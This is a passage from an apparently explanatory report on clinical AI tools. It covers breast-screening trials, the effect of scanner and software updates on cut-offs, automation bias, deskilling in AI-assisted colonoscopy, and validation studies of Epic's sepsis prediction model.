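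An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, is hopeful because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is reasonable but indirect evidence against large-scale overdiagnosis. None of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

There is also a limit to how far better reading can reduce interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, the radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 69% of the women. If the same was true in Sweden, a program that detected everything a person could see would prevent about three in ten interval cancers.

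MASAI tested one program on one type of mammography machine, in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. It also changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so it can't show which change raised detection. CAD also did well in its English trial but not in years of American use, and no deep-learning reader has a comparable record yet.

### PRAIM and other results from screening programmes

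The largest study in routine use is PRAIM, which Eisemann and colleagues carried out at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose case by case whether to use Vara's software.

The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see these tags in their worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

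Alerts were therefore rare. Radiologists saw 2,233 among 260,739 women, or about 9 per 1,000, and one in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists had much more reason to take these alerts seriously than CAD marks, which were nearly all false. Eisemann and colleagues count the resulting 204 cancers as ones radiologists would otherwise have missed. The true number is probably lower, because the other radiologist may have flagged some of them independently.

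After adjustment, the main result was 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a gain of 17.6%. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a gain of about 8%. The adjustment was needed because some radiologists used the AI software to read examinations tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. This left the AI group with fewer women who were likely to have cancer. The adjustment is in the right direction and held up in several checks, but more than half of the reported gain depends on it. Some of the paper's authors were Vara employees.

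Overdiagnosis is a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, which may never become dangerous. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was small enough to be due to chance. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

The normal tags may also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal. The other group found 25 among 107,164, and at that rate the AI group would have found about 36. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert, which may explain any missed cancers. But the AI group recalled women with normal tags slightly more often than the other group did, which is evidence against simple inattention. The numbers are small, and radiologists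 may have moved worrying cases to their old software.

Studies with other designs have also found gains. In ScreenTrustCAD, which Eisemann and colleagues summarise, software plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites a non-randomised study in which detection rose by 17% and false positives fell by 32%.

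### How a new scanner or an upgrade changes the results

Mammography machines process their images to suit the human eye, and most AI programs learn from the processed versions. The processing varies a great deal. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected settings from 498 British machines and found seven models, with two to seven versions of the control software in use on each model. Siemens machines used between 80% and 150% of the standard X-ray dose.

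A change that radiologists barely notice can shift a program's scores. In a made-up example, a program scores examinations from 0 to 100, and a clinic flags every woman who scores 60 or more. Of 1,000 women screened, 6 have cancer.

| Score | Women without cancer | Women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 20 | 4 |
| 60–69 | 30 | 1 |
| 50–59 | 60 | 1 |
| Under 50 | 884 | 0 |

At first the clinic flags 50 healthy women and 5 women with cancer. Then an upgrade sharpens the images, and every score rises by 10 points. The cut-off is still 60, so everyone who would have scored 50 to 59 now crosses it. The clinic now flags 110 healthy women and all 6 with cancer. False alarms have more than doubled because many healthy women had scores just below the cut-off.

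If the upgrade had lowered every score by 10 points instead, the clinic would flag only 20 healthy women but miss 2 of the 6 cancers. Staff would notice a doubling of false alarms within weeks, but a fall would look like an improvement, and the missed cancers might not come to light for two years. In a programme that sorts women as MASAI did, lower scores would also leave more women with a single reader.

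Both kinds of shift have occurred on real images. Mackenzie and colleagues describe a test on past screening images in which an AI program marked several times as many women for recall after an upgrade to the machines' image processing. The upgrade changed the images' sharpness, but the difference was hardly visible. Resetting the program's cut-off brought recalls back down.

Kelly and colleagues saw a similar rise when they ran Google's program at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. They set the cut-offs using images from about 2016, and the live test began in late 2023. The program flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The program's AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, so it still ranked women well by likelihood of cancer. After about two weeks the team changed the cut-offs, and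 the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Newer machines probably contributed to the rise, since the program had already flagged more women on a newer Hologic model than on an older one.

A Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026), found scores that were too low. The researchers ran a program from iCAD on 22,673 past examinations from three types of machine. They first applied one cut-off to all the examinations, then chose a separate one for each type of machine.

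| Machine | Women flagged, shared cut-off | Cancers flagged | Women flagged, own cut-off | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 12.9% | 65 of 74 |
| GE | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 17.2% | 19 of 21 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 8.4% | 27 of 35 |

With the shared cut-off, the program missed a third of the cancers on Philips images. A hospital that looked only at the number of flags might have thought the program worked best on those images. Separate cut-offs helped, but the program still missed 8 of the 35 cancers. A new cut-off corrects scores that are uniformly too high or too low, but it can't fix a program's poor ranking of women on unfamiliar images. An iCAD executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

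The Philips result is based on few cancers. The team also chose the cut-offs on the same examinations it used to test them, which makes the separate cut-offs look somewhat better than they would on new patients. Philips scores were still about 10 points lower after adjustment for age, breast density and other factors, so differences between the women don't seem to explain the gap.

### When the program itself changes

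Makers also update their programs. Larsen and colleagues ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening without the program, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. Of the 200 interval cancers, which surfaced later, the older version gave the top score to 90 and the newer one to 89.

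The total was stable even though the newer version raised 23 interval cancers to the top score and dropped 24 others from it. A woman's chance of having two readers could therefore depend on which version her clinic was using. The newer version also gave the top score to 963 of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 774 under the older version.

Trials take years, so their results often describe software that its maker has since replaced. A newer version of Transpara became available in December 2024, two years after MASAI enrolled its last participant. In PRAIM, Vara updated its AI models three times during the study, and the published figures average over all the versions.

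### When the program is wrong

A score or suggestion can also mislead the radiologist who sees it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 of these ratings were wrong.

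Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

These figures show that suggestions can strongly influence radiologists, but not how much accuracy a clinic would lose. The radiologists in the experiment always had a suggestion, so the gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Radiologists can also choose the wrong category without missing a cancer.

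Readers' average accuracy also depends on how many errors are planted. With 30% of suggestions wrong, inexperienced readers would average 62% correct (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20). If a real program were wrong 5% of the time and readers responded the same way, they would average 77%. But readers may check less carefully when errors are rare. Real errors also tend to fall on difficult images, where radiologists are less able to catch them, whereas the researchers chose which images had planted errors.

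Radiologists read mammograms differently in experiments than in routine screening, even without AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of examinations with far more cancers than usual. Without AI, they had much higher sensitivity and much lower specificity than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. With AI support, their sensitivity fell by 7%, whereas in MASAI the AI-supported group had the higher sensitivity.

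In PRAIM, which took place in real clinics, radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw and rejected the other 1,156, so they were not simply deferring to the program. Whether they were right to reject so many depends on how many of the women in those cases turn out to have cancer, which Eisemann and colleagues plan to check after two to three years.

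## Polyp detection in colonoscopy, and doctors' unaided skill

Polyp detectors run while the doctor is examining the patient, whereas mammography readers score finished images. In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube. She looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over many years, and usually removes them during the same examination.

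An endoscopist can miss an adenoma because it is hidden behind a fold or because she doesn't recognise it on the screen. The software helps only with recognition. *Efficacy of Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia in a Randomized Trial* (Repici, Badalamenti and colleagues, 2020) describes GI Genius, a deep-learning program that Medtronic sells. A colonoscopy produces about 50,000 video frames, and a polyp may be recognisable in only a few of them. The program checks the video live and draws a green box around anything that looks like a polyp. On recorded videos, it marked 99.7% of polyps and wrongly marked 0.9% of frames. At that rate, a full colonoscopy would have false boxes in about 450 frames, or 15 to 18 seconds of video.

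Researchers usually judge the doctor and the program together by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The rate does not measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. The rate matters because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But it counts a tiny adenoma the same as a large one. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, suggests that a high rate has predicted fewer cancers because it reflects a thorough inspection. If so, software that picks out tiny adenomas already in view could raise the rate without giving patients the same protection.

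### Large gains in the first trials

Repici and colleagues randomly assigned 685 patients at three Italian centres to colonoscopy with or without GI Genius. Six experienced doctors did all the examinations. The detection rate was 54.8% with the program and 40.4% without it. The share of patients whose largest adenoma was small (under 10 millimetres) rose from 32.3% to 44.3%, which accounts for 12 of the 14 extra percentage points. Doctors found advanced growths in 45 patients with the program and 36 without it, a difference that chance could explain.

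An earlier trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion*, found a rise from 20.3% to 29.1%. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials with an average gain of 8.1 points. Doctors using the software also remove more harmless growths. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which it says may expose patients to unnecessary procedures without preventing cancer.

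### Smaller gains in ordinary use

*Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) reports on a three-month test of GI Genius at a Stanford clinic. Doctors received the maker's standard training and decided when to turn the program on. The detection rate was 41.8% in 619 colonoscopies before the test and 40.1% in 619 during it.

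This result is less negative than it looks. After the team adjusted for changes at five other Stanford units that did not have the program, the estimated effect was slightly positive (odds ratio 1.14, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.56). From a baseline of 41.8%, that interval corresponds to anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 11, which includes the average gain from the trials. A study needs nearly 1,600 colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%.

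A much larger study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026), did find a gain. It compared 42 randomly chosen US Veterans Health Administration facilities that received GI Genius with 97 that did not. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the program and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points. That gain is an average over all colonoscopies at the equipped facilities, including any in which the doctor left the program off.

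Optional use, one of several reasons researchers have offered, does not convincingly explain why the trials found larger gains than most field studies. Stanford's doctors turned the program on in 97.2% of eligible colonoscopies without a clear benefit, while the veterans' facilities improved even though use was optional there too.

AI might help less when a doctor already finds nearly every polyp, but the evidence is mixed. Two smaller randomised trials found little difference among experienced doctors. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* (2024) reports detection rates of 44% with AI and 43% without it. ReachMD reports rates of 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without it in a private practice where each of the ten doctors had done more than 10,000 colonoscopies. Neither trial was large enough to rule out a five-point gain. In the veterans' study, doctors at every starting level improved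 by a similar amount. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News (2026) that he had expected doctors with low rates to benefit more, but even those who began above 65% improved.

In the same article, among doctors who began below a 40% benchmark, 55% reached it after their facility received the program, compared with 20% at facilities without it. Without a control group, a hospital that followed only its own doctors would have credited the software with all of the improvement.

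Ladabaum and colleagues suggest that trial doctors, who knew what the researchers hoped to find and could see whether the program was on, may have exposed more of the bowel lining when it was. In the Italian trial, doctors spent about the same time inspecting the bowel in both groups (417 seconds with the program and 435 without), so they weren't taking longer, but they could still have looked more carefully. This explanation is less plausible for 269 doctors doing routine work at 42 facilities. The program probably helps doctors find more adenomas, by around five points in ordinary use, which is less than the trials suggested and too small for a study like Stanford's to detect.

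It is still unknown whether patients get fewer cancers with AI assistance. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* (2026) describes a study of US health records that found fewer cancers between colonoscopies in 2022–2025 than in 2015–2019. The study compares two periods, so any other change in colonoscopy or in patients could account for the difference.

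### The Polish study of unaided detection

Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who regularly use AI perform when it is off. Four Polish centres had introduced a polyp detector made by Olympus in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the program was on or off. The team compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the program arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the program's introduction, to give doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

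| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, program off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, program on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the decline seems to have been in detecting less dangerous growths.

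The detection rate with the program on was 3.1 points below the rate before it arrived, although the last two rows alone would suggest that the program raised detection by 2.9 points. Budzyń and colleagues argue that other randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors who did the unaided colonoscopies were also using AI on other patients. This can't explain the gain in the veterans' study, where the comparison facilities did not have the program.

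The low rate with the program on also fits a simpler explanation. Something else could have reduced detection in every colonoscopy that winter, and the program could then have recovered part of the loss. Random assignment by date makes the last two rows of the table comparable with each other, but not with the first.

### Other explanations for the fall

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas, but the figures exclude the screening examinations that had stopped, so they don't show whether the doctors' total workload rose. Budzyń and colleagues list the suspension as a possible confounder. They had no data on bowel inspection times, which would have helped show whether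 doctors were rushing.

The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. Age can't account for much of the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 6 points. A three-year shift in median age is much too small to cause that. Differences in patients' reasons for having a colonoscopy are harder to rule out, because the reason was unknown for 35% of patients before and 40% after. People from a waiting list may have had less disease than others of the same age and sex.

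The result is unlikely to come from doctors choosing easy cases for unaided examination, because the equipment switched the program on or off automatically by date. But the doctors knew which days it was off, and may have made less effort then.

The fall was also concentrated among a few doctors. The five women's detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients. About 26 of these would have been the five women's patients, though the women did only 27% of the later unaided colonoscopies. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that a drop across several centres and most doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". The direction was consistent, but the size of the overall drop depends heavily on the five women.

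Budzyń and colleagues respond to the concern about changes over time by arguing that they kept the periods short, and that doctors with decades of experience were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons. By the same argument, a true loss of skill in three months would be surprising, and a change of habit is easier to believe. The researchers suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was running. Unlike the reliance of doctors who accept a wrong ECG printout, this reliance would persist after the computer was off.

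In letters about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this need not harm patients if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when AI fails. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study "hypothesis-generating" and say that new trials must establish whether the effect is real.

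### Attempts to find the effect elsewhere

A Japanese study found no decline in doctors' unaided detection. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without it, on similar patients. Unaided detection held steady among doctors who started with low detection rates and improved among those who started with high ones. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that some of the study's authors developed the software. It also wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest in less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were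 highly experienced.

The letter to *Endoscopy* suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, because doctors in the Japanese data found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But differences between the patients seem a more likely explanation than distraction, because the researchers did not assign patients at random and invasive cancers are generally harder to overlook than tiny adenomas. In the veterans' study, cancer detection did not differ significantly between facilities with and without the program.

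Pedersen, Mori and colleagues designed a study to address the question, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using GI Genius, while using it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

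| Doctors | Before | With the program | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The program helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Their detection rate was also higher after they stopped, but mostly because the patients were different, since the difference almost disappeared after adjustment. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval rules out a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller loss.

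Both results could still be right. The Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the program. The Norwegian measure also ignores polyps under 5 millimetres, and some of the Polish loss may have been in detecting those. The studies make a large, lasting loss of skill unlikely, but leave open the possibility that doctors look less carefully when a program they are used to is off.

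Guidance has so far relied on this thin evidence. According to Budzyń and colleagues, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned of deskilling in its 2019 guideline. Pedersen and colleagues report that the society has since published a curriculum for using AI safely.

### What would settle the question

A decisive study would randomly assign doctors or whole centres to use AI or work without it over the same months, so that events such as Poland's suspension of screening would affect both groups. Researchers would measure unaided detection in both groups before one group started using AI, at regular intervals during use, and some months after that group stopped. If the AI group's unaided detection fell during use, a later recovery would suggest that the cause was habit, and a lasting drop would suggest lost ability.

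Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with AI for one period and without it for another. A loss of skill in the first period could carry over into the second and distort the comparison. Comparison with a group that had never used AI would avoid this problem.

The study would also have to be large. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% probability takes about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group, and detecting a fall half that size takes about 3,400. The study would need even more than this because one doctor's results tend to resemble each other, so recruiting more doctors would help more than collecting more examinations from each. Video recordings would let independent reviewers check whether doctors were failing to recognise polyps on the screen or exposing less of the bowel lining.

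The veterans' facilities could have supplied most of this, because 97 of them were not exposed to the program, but Dominitz and colleagues describe the program's effect on unaided skill as undetermined. The health system has since bought the program for all its facilities, so a new study there would need to find unexposed doctors elsewhere.

Hospitals can still regularly measure how well doctors detect polyps without the program. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals audit results with and without AI separately and schedule practice with it off. The veterans' system does about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, so turning the program off for a random 5% of them would provide 12,000 unaided examinations a year to track. If the difference found in the system's own study held, doctors would find an adenoma in about 590 fewer of those patients each year, a harm to weigh against the chance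 of catching a wider decline. The results would be more useful for tracking the whole system than for judging individual doctors, since one doctor's detection rate over 100 colonoscopies is uncertain by nearly 10 percentage points in either direction.

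## Sepsis alerts in hospital record systems

A sepsis alert recalculates every patient's risk day and night from the hospital's routine electronic records, and interrupts staff when the risk looks high. ECG programs, mammography readers and polyp detectors instead work on a recording or image that a doctor has asked for.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment with antibiotics and intravenous fluids improves survival. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But signs of sepsis such as fever, a fast heartbeat and low blood pressure have many other causes, and doctors may be sure only in hindsight that a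 patient had it.

### How the Epic Sepsis Model produces an alert

Epic Systems sells the electronic record system that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside that system. Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters (visits or hospital stays), according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model uses penalised logistic regression, which gives each item in the record a weight, adds up the weighted items and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. "Penalised" means the fitting procedure keeps the weights small unless the data clearly support larger ones.

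The items include the patient's age, laboratory results and medication. The model updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a cut-off between 5 and 8. At two county hospitals in Houston, a warning pops up when a doctor or nurse opens the record of a patient who has scored 6 or more (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

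In an invented example, a sepsis model gives a woman with pneumonia a score of 2 on arrival. Two hours later her heart rate has risen and her score is 4. Her doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The model treats antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so the order raises her score to 7 and sets off the alert. The alert is correct, but it comes after the doctor has ordered treatment.

### Adoption before independent testing

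Hundreds of US hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis prediction model when University of Michigan researchers published a test of it in June 2021. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the researchers blamed its spread on loose federal regulation and on how easily hospitals could add it to their record systems. Hospitals also had good reasons to want an alert, since treatment guidelines strongly recommend screening inpatients for sepsis and federal agencies judge hospitals on how they handle it.

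Michigan's hospital had a licence to use the model. Epic told customers that the model was highly accurate but disclosed little about how it worked. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, argued that Epic's work needed more scrutiny because the company both made models and controlled the system through which hospitals got them.

### Michigan's test of the first version

The Michigan team compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The table shows the results at the hospital's cut-off of 6.

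| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33% and the positive predictive value was 12%. If staff evaluated each flagged patient only once, they would have to evaluate about 8 to find one with sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. If they responded every time the score was above the cut-off, looking for sepsis that would begin in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case.

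An alert is most useful when doctors have been slow to act. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics, or one in every 38 patients it flagged. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the sepsis patients it missed got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who did not. The model therefore flagged only about a fifth of the sepsis patients who did not get timely antibiotics (183 of roughly 860).

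Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low cut-off, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. That is true, but Michigan's cut-off of 6 was within the range Epic suggested, and a higher one would have missed more than the two-thirds of cases already missed at 6. The choice of cut-off also can't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all possible cut-offs.

A later review supported Michigan's result. It pooled independent tests of the model and found an average AUC of 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic pointed out that the review mostly covered its first-generation models.

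### How a model can score well by following doctors

Singh said the two teams had defined sepsis and its onset differently; he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating its figures. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. If doctors overlook a case, it may never receive the code, and then the model's failure to flag it doesn't count as a miss. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model that fits such data well has learned to predict which cases doctors will recognise and when they will recognise them.

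Results also depend on which of a patient's scores are counted. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covers 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The researchers took each patient's highest score in each of three periods. The last period ended at the first order suggesting that a doctor suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria) or a lactate test (which can show that organs are short of oxygen).

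| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The apparently excellent result in the first row includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. In the last row, the positive predictive value is about the same as the overall rate of sepsis, so staff would have done about as well by picking patients at random. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered at least one of the four items before the patient met the definition.

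Earlier prediction is harder for any model because less information is available. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patients' histories but no doctors' orders. Between the second and third rows, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So more than half of the drop in Epic's AUC might have happened anyway, and the rest probably reflects the model's dependence on what doctors had already done.

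Part of the drop from the first row to the second may come from how the patients were compared. Half of the patients with sepsis met the definition within 5 hours of admission, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. A longer stay gives the score more chances to reach a high value, so cutting off sepsis patients' scores early tends to lower their ranking.

Timing also changed the results in Houston, where Ostermayer and colleagues studied 145,885 emergency visits in 2023. The alert appeared in 2,253 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis, a sensitivity of 41%, but in half of those cases it appeared only after sepsis had begun. When the team counted only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, correct alerts fell to 550 and the positive predictive value fell from 31% to 8%. The team reports a sensitivity of 14.7% for this window, but excludes patients with sepsis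 whose alerts came at other times. The 550 correct alerts cover 10% of all 5,433 visits with sepsis.

### The second version in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by those before it. Hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using this version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

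Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, each of which had retrained it locally (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). For comparison, they set the cut-off in each system to give 60% sensitivity.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
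| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Evaluations per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

A hospital could not safely copy another's cut-off. At Michigan, for example, a cut-off of 37 would have caught far fewer than 60% of sepsis cases. A higher AUC also does not always mean more trustworthy alerts. MetroHealth has a higher AUC than Oregon but a lower positive predictive value, because sepsis is less common among its patients.

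The 60% sensitivity figure also omits some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless standard blood count results are available, so the team excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without those results. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, sensitivity there falls to about 42%.

The new version clearly outperformed the old one when the team ran both on the same encounters. But the old version's AUC on those encounters ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, which in some systems was well above the 0.63 found in 2021. Much of the apparent improvement from 0.63 to as high as 0.92 must therefore come from differences in the patients or the definition of sepsis.

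One such difference is that the 2026 study included people who came to an emergency department and went home. Most of them are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis, so including them can raise the AUC considerably. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, where 68% of the patients had gone home from the emergency department. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. This is the effect of case mix that Usher-Smith and colleagues described.

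Hospitals with sicker patients get worse results from the alerts for the same reason. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine hospitals, in which the first version of the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. In the 2026 study, the two hospital systems with the lowest AUCs were large specialist centres. More of their patients developed sepsis after leaving the emergency department, when it is harder to distinguish from their other problems.

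Dutta and colleagues also tested three definitions of sepsis on the same patients and scores. All three require signs of organ damage, but each requires different evidence of infection.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

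A vendor could correctly quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85 for the same software. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, which counts an infection only if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model flagged a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated, the alert would count as false. An alert could also look correct only because it prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. The team found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

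The second version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. In the four health systems, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate. Dutta and colleagues also say they found no significant loss before doctors recognised sepsis. But in their figures, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped counting scores at the first lactate order. In Kamran's study, that order was the most common first sign that doctors were concerned. The remaining patients may have been sicker and harder to rank, so the fall doesn't prove that the model was relying on the order.

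### One AUC for stays and another for predictions

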